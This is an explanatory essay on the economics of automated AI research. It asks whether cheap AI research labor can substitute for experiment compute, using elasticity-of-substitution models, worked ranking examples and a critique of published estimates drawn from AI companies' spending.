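# Can abundant AI research labor replace experiment compute?

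## Research labor, experiment compute and the preference for cheap tests

AI research takes large amounts of cognitive labor and computing power. The cognitive labor, which people or AI systems can do, consists of coming up with ideas for better models, planning tests, writing code and interpreting the results. The computing power used to run the tests is called experiment compute. Researchers need these tests because they can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to a large model will help.

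AI systems now do a growing part of the thinking in AI research. An automated researcher, an AI system that does research with little or no human help, can work around the clock and in thousands of copies. The price of cognitive labor could therefore fall far while test runs stay expensive. Researchers might respond by thinking harder about each test, running fewer of them, and spending the savings on ideas that cost a lot to test. Or they might have far more ideas than they can try, and default to those that are cheapest to test. Which response is more common affects how fast AI improves and which kinds of improvement researchers find.

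### From proposal to large run

Suppose a researcher thinks that a new way of passing information between the layers of a language model would let it learn more from the same text. So far, the idea has required only labor. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, divides this labor between the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results, choose among ideas and allocate compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Allocating compute takes thought, so better thinking can change how a laboratory uses its compute as well as what it does with the results.

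The researcher first trains two small models on the same data, one with the change and one without, and compares their errors. She probably repeats this with different random starting points, since identical setups can give different results by chance. A small run used to predict the result of a large one is called a proxy experiment. It might use, say, a ten-thousandth of the compute of the company's largest training run, and may finish within hours.

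If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger model sizes and looks at the trend. This step also takes labor, because someone has to decide whether a gain that shrinks as size increases will eventually vanish, or whether a bug in the code produced it. Other changes, called scale-dependent improvements, help more as the model grows, and small runs will understate their value or miss it.

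Before the company commits to the idea, it may want a near-frontier experiment, a test run close in size to the largest current training runs. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the AI industry, notes that people in the field often call the experimental runs that prepare for a final one "derisking runs". The final training run then produces the model that the company releases, and the compute it uses doesn't count as experiment compute.

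Automated researchers need computing power too. They use inference compute, which is the computing power that goes into running AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In a shared pool, an hour of automated thinking can take compute away from an experiment. Automated labor may need little compute for the amount of research it does, but it always needs some.

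### Substitutes and complements

Research effort is the combined effect of labor and compute on the rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same level of ability with less training compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They treat experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs to this progress, and point out that a shortage of either could slow it.

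The harm from a shortage of one input depends on how well the other can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the cost-minimizing ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. For example, a landscaping contractor can move earth with diggers or with people using shovels. If diggers become one percent more expensive relative to wages, and the cheapest way to do the job then uses two percent more workers per digger, σ is 2. Inputs with σ above 1 are called gross substitutes, and a contractor with few diggers can still finish the job by hiring more workers. If the workers' job is instead to drive the diggers, each machine needs one driver whatever the prices, so σ is close to zero and extra drivers have no work to do.

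When the elasticity of substitution (σ) between two inputs is anywhere below 1, they are gross complements, and a fixed amount of one caps what any amount of the other can achieve. The cap is higher when σ is closer to 1. At exactly 1 there is no cap, but doubling labor while compute stays fixed gives less than double the result. Much of the argument over AI research is about whether extra researchers can substitute for compute or need more of it to be productive.

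A related quantity is the labor price of compute, the amount of cognitive labor one would give up for one more unit of experiment compute. Epoch AI uses about $2 an hour as the rental price of an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. If a researcher's work costs $200 an hour, a chip-hour costs the same as 36 seconds of research. If automated researchers deliver equally good work for $2 an hour, a chip-hour costs the same as a full hour of research, so the labor price of compute is a hundred times higher even though the rental price hasn't changed.

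### How much compute goes to experiments

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for roughly a tenth of this.

Parts of the estimate are uncertain. The $5 billion comes from press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was still a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion. It also had to estimate the cost of the final runs from inputs such as the likely size of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5.

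*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, based on what they disclosed when they went public. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over the period covered and Z.ai spent $216 million over its own, so the pattern holds despite a large difference in scale. The evidence is mixed on whether followers need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works for the leaders. MiniMax's share is consistent with that idea, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo models, and without them the share drops to about 12 percent.

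The 90 percent figure is a ceiling on the experiment share at OpenAI in 2024, and the true share could be a good deal lower. Denain and Wu's remainder also includes the generation of synthetic training data and models that the company trained but never released. In addition, the figures measure dollars rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, between jobs or after a crash.

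Even if OpenAI had spent the whole remainder on experiments, it could have repeated that year's final runs only about nine times. A company that tries hundreds of ideas therefore has to test nearly all of them at small scale. More money may not change this, because the largest runs grow too. If experiment compute and the size of the largest run both rise tenfold, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

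Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's stock-market filing that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not break that sum down further, and internal use presumably includes a lot of inference compute for Claude's own research work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 split still holds.

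Compute is scarce at these companies in the sense that every chip has another use, which is enough to make researchers economize. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Yet Anthropic describes itself as constantly short of compute, with more demand from customers than it can serve.

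### How much of the labor AI supplies

By late 2026 AI systems took part in most of the research work at Anthropic, though the numbers are largely self-reported. The company published its own ratings in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Claude did at least large chunks of the work, under close human direction, on more than 90 percent of the company's AI R&D (Engadget, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). On 26 percent it "led", meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. It worked fully autonomously on none of the work that Anthropic measured. Over 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on the company's internal platform (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026). METR, a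 nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings in November. Staff who used the strongest internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews. The gap could arise because compute is holding research back or because staff overrate the help they get. Outsiders can do little to determine which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a response that AI is speeding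 up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Economy and bias

A laboratory with a fixed compute budget should judge each idea by its expected progress per unit of compute. Tests that use little compute often do well by this measure. Suppose a team has 1,000 units of compute per quarter. It can test small tweaks at 10 units each, and each tweak reduces the compute needed for training by 0.1 percent on average. It can also test a new architecture (a different basic model design) at 600 units, with a one-in-five chance of a 20 percent reduction, or 4 percent on average. The same 600 units is enough to test 60 tweaks, which together would yield a reduction of about 6 percent, so the team should test the tweaks and would not be short-sighted in doing so.

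Now suppose that the team has used up its good tweaks and the remaining ones bring only 0.03 percent each. Sixty of them are worth about 1.8 percent, while the architecture is still worth 4 percent. A team that keeps testing tweaks has a bias toward cheap tests: it chooses ideas because they need little compute to test and passes over more valuable ideas that need a lot. The two teams look the same from outside, since both run many small experiments. Only someone who knew what the untested ideas would have returned could tell the teams apart, and usually nobody knows that.

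Such a bias might persist for ordinary reasons. Small runs give answers quickly, which appeals to researchers whose colleagues judge them by results. A large run needs approval from someone who will remember if it fails. And where each researcher gets a small personal allowance of compute, no one has enough for a large test, even if everyone agrees that it is the best use of the total.

Scale-dependent improvements cause a subtler problem. Suppose the new architecture saves 1 percent in a small run, too little to distinguish from luck, and 20 percent in the largest one. A team that screens every idea with small runs will drop it. The team may weigh gain against compute correctly but underestimate the gain, and only a large run, or a better way of predicting its result, would correct the estimate.

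### Two effects of cheaper labor

The effect of cheaper labor on this choice is easiest to isolate if the compute budget stays fixed, but in practice it does not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli estimates that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra R&D compute. METR also saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but a compute bottleneck would be hard to detect at a company that keeps adding compute.

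Suppose the same team is limited to 1,000 units of compute. Testing all 80 tweaks on its list would use 800 units, leaving too few for the architecture test. Automated researchers then go through the records of earlier runs, check the proposals line by line, and find that 60 of the 80 either repeat something the team has already tried or contain a flaw that would spoil the result. Testing the other 20 takes 200 units, so labor has replaced 600 units of compute, and the team has enough left for the architecture test.

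The opposing effect appears when a team starts with only 20 good tweaks. Testing them takes 200 units of compute and leaves 800, so the team also runs the architecture test because it has no better use for the compute. Automated researchers then propose 500 more tweaks, each as promising as the old ones. The architecture test would now displace 60 tweaks worth about 6 percent, for an expected gain of 4 percent, so the team drops it. Compute has become more valuable relative to labor, and ideas that need a lot of it are no longer tested. This is the right choice if the team's estimates are correct. But if the new tweaks are really worth only 0.03 percent each, the 60 tweaks are worth 1.8 percent, and a team that hasn't noticed is biased toward small tests.

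## Working out how cheaper labor changes the choice of experiments

Whether a team drops a large test as small ones become more numerous depends on how much labor it would trade for a unit of compute. This exchange rate depends on how much labor and compute the team has and how well one can replace the other. The team can use the rate to add up the labor and compute an idea needs, then compare the total with the benefit the idea would bring.

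### The labor price of compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems from improving themselves faster and faster. They describe research with the constant-elasticity production function, a formula that economists also fit to factories and whole economies. If K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labor, research effort F is

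F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute counts relative to labor. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which the formula holds constant for all amounts of labor and compute. At σ = 1, the exponent ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so its limit as σ approaches 1, K^γ × L^(1 − γ), replaces it. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any σ.

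A second equation turns research effort into algorithmic progress. It accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and for ideas getting harder to find. Both affect the speed of progress, but neither changes the trade-off between labor and compute, because these inputs affect progress only through F.

One more unit of compute adds γK^(ρ − 1) × F^(1 − ρ) to research effort, and one more unit of labor adds (1 − γ)L^(ρ − 1) × F^(1 − ρ). Dividing the gain from compute by the gain from labor gives the labor price of compute, p. The F terms cancel, and since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, the result is

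p = γ/(1 − γ) × (L/K)^(1/σ)

If a laboratory's labor grows 100-fold while its experiment compute stays the same, the price of compute relative to labor rises by a factor of 100^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. That factor is about 6 if σ is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates from AI companies' spending. It is 100 if σ is 1, and 10,000 if σ is 0.5.

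A unit of compute therefore becomes worth more labor at every finite σ, even when labor and compute are gross substitutes. A contractor with a hundred times as many workers and the same few mechanical diggers would give up more hours of shovel work than before for one more digger, even if workers with shovels could do the whole job. The amount of labor that a unit of compute is worth would stay the same only if the two were perfect substitutes, where σ is infinite.

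How much the laboratory's total output depends on compute differs according to whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard result that, if a laboratory minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by one percent. The table applies this result to a laboratory that initially splits its budget equally between labor and compute, with both inputs valued at their new relative price after the 100-fold rise in labor.

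| σ | Labor price of compute rises by a factor of | Compute's share of total cost afterwards | Gain in research effort from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 6 | about 6% | about 0.06% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.99% |

At σ = 2.58, an extra chip is worth six times as much labor as before, yet the laboratory would gain little from more chips. At σ = 0.5, more chips are almost the only thing that would help the laboratory.

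In the cases so far, the amount of labor rises while compute stays fixed. A laboratory that can buy both at market prices instead adjusts its mix until p equals the rental price of compute divided by the wage. If labor becomes 100 times cheaper, p rises 100-fold whatever σ is, and σ determines how far the mix shifts. The ratio of labor to compute rises 10-fold at σ = 0.5, 100-fold at σ = 1 and about 145,000-fold at σ = 2.58.

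Automated researchers combine the two cases because they turn compute into labor. Whitfill and Wu write total labor as L = H + A × K_inf/c, where H is human labor, K_inf is inference compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and c is the compute that one automated researcher needs when A is 1. Moving one unit of compute from experiments to inference yields A/c units of labor. A laboratory with a single pool of chips gets the most research effort when p, the labor price of compute, equals A/c, because otherwise it could gain by moving chips from one use to the other. If better algorithms let automated researchers run on a tenth of the compute, p rises tenfold.

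This follows from the equations and assumes that the laboratory divides its chips well, which nobody outside it can check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of when AI labor can replace human labor in research, leaves the division of compute among its uses to future work.

The size of the price rise is less certain than its direction. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. Automated research could change the ratio by several orders of magnitude, and the estimated σ may be wrong over that range. The factor of 10,000 at σ = 0.5 is especially uncertain because a small error in a low σ changes the exponent a lot. At σ = 0.6, the factor is about 2,200.

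### Ranking two ideas

A team with limited labor and compute makes the most progress by ranking ideas by value divided by the total resources they need, then working down the list. The total for each idea, in units of labor, is the labor it needs plus p times the compute it needs. This rule is close to optimal as long as each test uses a small part of the budget. When one test would use more than half, the team also has to consider what it could do with the remainder.

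In an illustrative example, idea A is a small tweak with a value of 1 that needs 1 unit of compute and 10 of labor. Idea B is a new architecture with a value of 20 that needs 25 units of compute and 20 of labor. If p is the price of a unit of compute measured in units of labor, A's value per unit of cost is 1/(10 + p) and B's is 20/(20 + 25p). The two are equal when 20 + 25p = 200 + 20p, which gives p = 36. B ranks higher only when p is below 36.

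This happens because compute makes up a larger share of B's cost than of A's. B brings twenty times the value of A. At a compute price of 1, B costs about four times as much as A. At a compute price of 100, labor hardly affects either cost, and B costs almost 23 times as much.

If the price starts at 1, the increase in the ratio of labor to compute needed to bring it to 36 depends on σ. The increase is sixfold at σ = 0.5, 36-fold at σ = 1, and roughly 10,000-fold at σ = 2.58. Strong substitution delays the switch to A for a long time but doesn't prevent it.

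The calculation has so far assumed that each test needs a fixed amount of compute. Suppose the team can spend another 200 units of labor on B. The team might work out in advance which versions of the architecture cannot work, or find a smaller test that answers the same question. B's compute then falls from 25 units to 10, and its labor rises from 20 to 220. Using 200 units of labor to save 15 units of compute is worthwhile at any price above about 13 units of labor per unit of compute.

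| Labor price of compute | A: value per 1,000 units of cost | B: value per 1,000 units of cost | B after 200 more units of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 444 | 87 |
| 6 | 63 | 118 | 71 |
| 36 | 22 | 22 | 34 |
| 100 | 9 | 8 | 16 |

At a compute price of 100, the extra thinking cuts B's total cost from 2,520 to 1,220 and makes B the better choice again. If the team can do this thinking for B but not for A, B is the better choice at every compute price, because the team can use B's original plan when compute is cheap and the revised plan when it is expensive.

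*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) offers some evidence that ideas like B exist. It argues that the most valuable advances in language models have needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Josephson and his colleagues tested several known improvements on a model of 165 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed to reach the same error by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson estimates that the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale.

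The comparison shows that one idea needing a lot of compute to test can be worth far more than several needing less, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Josephson says that nearly all the scale-dependent improvements his team found were the transformer and its derivatives. The team also classified advances partly from the literature, without testing each at several sizes, and left out the training that turns a raw language model into a finished product. B's 20-to-1 advantage in value is plausible for a rare architecture but probably far too high for a typical one.

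### When thinking favors the costly idea

As labor becomes nearly free, p grows without limit. Dividing an idea's total cost by p gives its compute plus a labor term, labor/p, which shrinks toward zero. Ideas then rank by value per unit of compute. A scores 1 and B scores 20/25, or 0.8, so A ranks above B.

Suppose thinking cuts A's compute by a factor of f_A and B's by a factor of f_B. The scores become f_A and 0.8 × f_B. If both factors are 2.5, A scores 2.5 and B scores 2, so A leads by the same proportion as before. B gains on A only if f_B is larger than f_A, and overtakes it only if f_B is more than 1.25 times f_A. In general, when labor is nearly free, the bias toward low-compute tests weakens only if thinking cuts compute by a larger factor for high-compute ideas than for low-compute ones.

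The change in how attractive two experiments are relative to each other depends on the factor by which each one's compute falls, not on the absolute savings. Cutting A from 1 unit to 0.25 reduces its compute by a factor of four, while cutting B from 25 units to 12.5 only halves it. A therefore becomes more attractive relative to B, even though the cut to B saves far more compute.

While labor still has a noticeable cost, the absolute amount of compute saved also matters, which favors the more expensive idea. Suppose 200 units of labor would also cut A's compute by a factor of 2.5, from 1 unit to 0.4. That saves only 0.6 units, so it isn't worth the labor until the price of compute passes 333. B's saving is much larger and is worth the labor once the price passes 13. If labor can be used to save compute on either idea, B is the better choice up to a price of 1,990, compared with 36 if labor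 can't save compute. There could be a long period in which researchers think hard about their largest tests and simply run the small ones, which would favor expensive ideas. But once labor is cheap enough to use on every test, that advantage disappears unless labor cuts compute by a different factor for each idea.

A biased team would switch to A before the price reaches 36, because it overestimates how many units large tests use. Suppose it counts a test of K units as K^1.25 units, so that B's 25 units count as about 56. If thinking cuts both tests by the same factor, the team's estimates also fall by equal factors, and the ranking again stays the same. For both biased and unbiased teams, B gains ground only if its test is cut by a larger factor than A's. To overtake A, B needs a cut about 2.3 times as large as A's with the biased team, compared with 1.25 times with an unbiased one.

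An exception is when each researcher has a small compute allowance. If the limit is 12 units each, cutting the compute for every test by a factor of 2.5 brings B down from 25 units to 10, so a researcher can run it.

Cutting the compute for every test by the same proportion also lets a team get further down its list. Halving it has the same effect as doubling the compute budget, so the team may reach B after testing everything that ranks higher. The team whose automated researchers threw out 60 of 80 tweaks reached its architecture test this way, even though the researchers cut the compute needed for the tweaks to a quarter and didn't reduce the compute needed for the architecture test.

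Ideas that are cheap to test may also lose value as a laboratory works through them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose compute cost has two parts, only the second of which AI helps to improve. If each part costs 50 units, halving the second saves 25 units, halving it again saves 12.5, and the total saving cannot exceed 50. If the value of ideas like A falls below 0.8 for this reason, B leads at any price of compute, even if no one works on making its test smaller. How soon that happens depends on whether automated researchers find new kinds of cheap improvement as quickly as they exhaust the old ones.

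Code that speeds up every training run equally cuts the compute needed for every experiment by the same proportion. Better prediction from small runs probably does more for ideas that need large experiments, because a near-frontier experiment can shrink much more than a test that is already small. Whitfill and Wu include this in a variant of their model, where x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale predicts the full result accurately, x is 1,000. They point out that a fixed x has no effect on their estimate of σ. But if automated researchers raised x, they would shrink the tests needed for ideas that now require large experiments, and that kind of change could help B.

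Thinking might instead save more on tests that use little compute. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, compares innovation to a search over a landscape where height represents the quality of a design. If every height is an independent random draw, knowing some of them reveals nothing about the others, and AI cannot reduce the number of tests needed. If the landscape has underlying structure, AI could help a great deal. Small tweaks, which use little compute to test, tend to resemble things that laboratories have tried many times, so AI could predict their results more easily than those of a new architecture, which may resemble very little in the laboratories' records.

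Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help more where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, than where it takes many, as in improving architectures. They base this on first principles and call for data on which kinds of algorithm gain most. Their expectation concerns how quickly researchers make progress in each area, which is related to the factors f_A and f_B but distinct from them. For example, an automated researcher could learn a lot from thousands of small tests without shrinking any of them.

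### Why one elasticity cannot settle the question

The formula for research effort includes total labor and total compute, but not individual ideas. A laboratory can replace compute with labor by thinking more about each test and making it smaller, or by leaving its tests as they are and choosing ideas that need less compute. Both appear in the formula as labor replacing compute, but only smaller tests help someone who wants to pursue an idea that needs a lot of compute.

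Economists know this problem from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, worked out how the elasticity for a whole industry depends on what happens in and between its plants. In the simplest version of their model,

σ_total = (1 − χ) × σ_plant + χ × ε

Here σ_plant measures how easily a single plant replaces labor with capital. ε measures how readily customers switch to another plant's product when relative prices change. χ measures how much plants differ in capital's share of their costs, from zero when all plants have the same share to 1 when every plant uses only capital or only labor. When wages rise, each plant uses somewhat more capital, and plants that already rely on capital gain customers because their costs rise less.

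Oberfield and Raval found elasticities of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants in US manufacturing and 0.5 to 0.7 for the sector as a whole. About a third of the substitution came from business moving between plants.

The same formula can describe a laboratory if ideas take the place of plants and ε measures how readily the laboratory gives up progress on one idea for progress on another. The match is loose, because a laboratory doesn't sell its ideas to customers. Still, two laboratories with χ = 0.5 can have the same total elasticity of 1 and adjust to cheaper labor in different ways. At the first, σ is 1 for each idea and ε is 1. When labor gets cheaper, researchers put more thought and less compute into each test, and each idea keeps its share of the budget. At the second, σ is 0 for each idea, so more thinking saves no compute, and ε is 2. This laboratory adjusts only by moving its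 budget away from ideas that depend heavily on compute.

Oberfield and Raval cite a more extreme result from 1955, when the economist Houthakker showed that an economy can have an elasticity of substitution of 1 even if every production unit in it needs capital and labor in fixed proportions. The result requires a particular statistical distribution of productivity across units, and there is no reason to think that research ideas follow it exactly. But it means that even solid evidence of substitution at the level of a company would not show that thinking had reduced the compute needed for any single test.

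Whitfill and Wu cannot separate the two kinds of substitution because their data have only one observation per company per year. Better wage and compute figures would make the estimate of σ more reliable but would not solve this problem.

The distinction also changes the implications of one of the main arguments for high substitutability. Davidson expects labor to replace compute more easily in some sources of AI progress than in others, and thinks laboratories will end up using whichever source makes the best use of abundant labor. He draws on the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that a shortage of equipment limits what an influx of workers can produce until firms invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. This could take decades in factories, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might reorganize their work within days or weeks.

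If he is right, compute is less of an obstacle to fast progress than short-run estimates of σ imply. But the methods that make the best use of abundant labor could well be those that need few large tests. A laboratory might then keep progressing quickly by moving its research away from ideas that need large tests, and its preference for small tests would grow stronger even as σ rose. Checking for this would require records of how much compute similar questions took to answer before and after labor became cheap, with large and small tests counted separately.

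## Estimating the elasticity of substitution from laboratories' spending

Laboratories do not publish detailed records, but outsiders can estimate how many people a company employs, what it pays them and roughly how much compute it uses. Whitfill and Wu did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024. If the input researchers need is compute, their data give an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means labor easily replaces compute. If the input is near-frontier experiments, σ is about zero, which means extra labor is nearly useless without more of those experiments.

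### From prices to σ

Suppose a company buys its research effort as cheaply as it can, so that the labor price of compute equals the rental price of compute, r, divided by the wage, w. Putting the formula for the labor price into this condition and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is experiment compute and H is human labor. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems supplied no research labor before 2025, though they consider 2024 a borderline case. The constant depends on σ and on the weight γ.

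In this equation σ is the slope of a line. If compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages and the company uses 10 times as much compute per employee in response, σ is 1 and the split of its spending stays the same. If it uses 100 times as much, σ is 2 and compute takes up a larger share of its spending. If it uses only about three times as much, σ is 0.5.

The method needs no measure of algorithmic progress. It also doesn't depend on how much research the company wants to do or how large its next model will be, because a cost-minimizing company buys any given amount of research effort as cheaply as it can.

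Whitfill and Wu fit the line to 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list for the four companies add up to only 25. Each company gets its own constant, so the slope reflects how each company changed over time and isn't distorted by a company that has always used a lot of compute per employee.

The slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Much of the data is guesswork, so Whitfill and Wu also ran simulations that add random errors to it, which raises the standard error to 0.66. With that larger standard error, a 95 percent interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9, entirely in the range of gross substitutes. But the uncertainty may be larger still, because standard errors that group the data by company tend to be too small when there are only four companies.

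### Counting experiments instead of compute

Researchers may need larger tests as the largest models grow. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu replace experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for, E = x × K/T. Here T is the compute that the company uses for training, and x is again the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. The equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

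The coefficient on prices is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 in the simulations. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. With the larger standard error, values up to about 0.7 are also compatible with the data. The equation implies that the coefficient on training compute equals 1 − σ. Checking this would be useful, but the paper's tables contain only the coefficient on prices.

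A hypothetical company shows how the same history can produce both answers. Compute becomes 10 times cheaper while wages stay the same. The company's largest training run and its experiment compute each grow 1,000-fold, and its staff grows 10-fold. Experiment compute per employee has risen 100-fold after a 10-fold fall in its price relative to wages, so σ is 2.

A near-frontier experiment, however, now uses 1,000 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. The company has ten times the staff but runs the same number of these experiments, or a tenth as many per employee. A 100-fold rise in price has therefore cut the ratio of experiments to staff only 10-fold, so σ is 0.5.

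The right input is raw compute if a useful test takes a fixed amount of compute however large the best models become, and near-frontier experiments if it takes a fixed fraction of the largest run. The true relationship could well be in between, but assuming so doesn't give a σ in between. Suppose that the size of a useful test grows with the square root of the largest run. In the example, such a test now costs about three times as much as before, and the company runs about three times as many per employee. No value of σ can explain a company using more of an input per employee when the input's relative price has risen.

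Something other than price must then have made compute more attractive. For real companies, the obvious candidate is that between 2014 and 2024 researchers learned that larger models improve predictably, and investors funded them. In the model this would appear as a rise in γ, the weight on compute. If σ in the example were 1, cheaper compute would explain a 10-fold rise in compute per employee, and the other factor of 10 could come from γ rising from 0.10 to about 0.53. The regression cannot separate this from a σ of 2 if compute got steadily cheaper over the same years. Giving each company its own constant does not help, because that removes only the differences between companies that stay the same over time. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training compute accounts for much of the variation in their data.

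### One third for every company and year

The data on experiment compute are the weakest part of the estimate. Whitfill and Wu take training compute from Epoch AI's database of notable models, add it up for each company and year, and divide by three to get experiment compute. If a company released no major model in a year, they reuse the figure from the year before. They divide by three because The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

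Dividing by three for every company and year makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the ratio of experiments to staff varies only with staff. The data therefore cannot show whether companies ran fewer large experiments as these became more expensive.

With K equal to T/3, the left side of the equation is ln T − ln H − ln 3, and ln T is also on the right side. Once the regression controls for training compute, the coefficient on prices is the response of headcount to prices with the sign reversed. The estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, headcount was about 0.1 percent higher when wages were 1 percent higher relative to compute prices. Because training compute appears on both sides, it is unsurprising that the regression accounts for 98 percent of the variation in compute per employee.

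The same problem weakens Whitfill and Wu's main argument against the version with raw compute. They point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute as a control should not change the coefficient on prices, yet the coefficient falls from 2.58 to −0.10. This would be a good test if they had measured experiment compute separately. They did not, so any error in their figure for experiment compute is also in the control, and the coefficient would probably change even if raw compute were the right input.

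A ratio of one third is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If the rest went to experiments, the ratio of experiment compute to final training compute was about 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3, a 27-fold difference. Much of the gap probably arises because "training" in OpenAI's accounts seems to cover far more than the final runs of released models. Epoch AI's database lists individual notable models, most of them released, so its compute figures mostly cover final runs. Whitfill and Wu apply the one-third ratio to these figures, even though the ratio seems to be based on a broader definition of training.

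An error of the same size in every year would change only the constant, not σ. A change over time in the ratio of experiment compute to the largest run is more serious because it would affect the estimate of σ. The ratio differs between companies, since Denain and Wu's figures imply about 3.4 to 1 at MiniMax and 7 to 1 at Z.ai. How it changed at the four companies in the sample is unknown. The table shows what σ would be for the invented company if its ratio had also changed.

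| Ratio of experiment compute to largest run | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a ninth | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Stays the same | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Rises ninefold | 2.95 | 0.02 |

Both estimates move close to 1 if the ratio falls and further apart if it rises. Whitfill and Wu warn that a large change in the ratio could make both estimates wrong, and the one for near-frontier experiments badly wrong.

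One reader of an early version calculated that the authors' method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. The authors replied that an undercount does not change the estimate of σ as long as it is unrelated to the relative price of compute. That is correct, but the undercount may well have grown as compute got cheaper, because companies have become more secretive about their models and spend more on work that never appears in a released model.

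### Other versions of the estimate

Whitfill and Wu repeated the regressions with different samples and methods. The table gives σ with the standard error in parentheses.

| Version | Firm-years | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 on | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
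| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The estimate with raw compute drops to 1.49 for the years from 2020 on, which are the most relevant to current AI research. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the data from these years alone are not enough to tell whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements.

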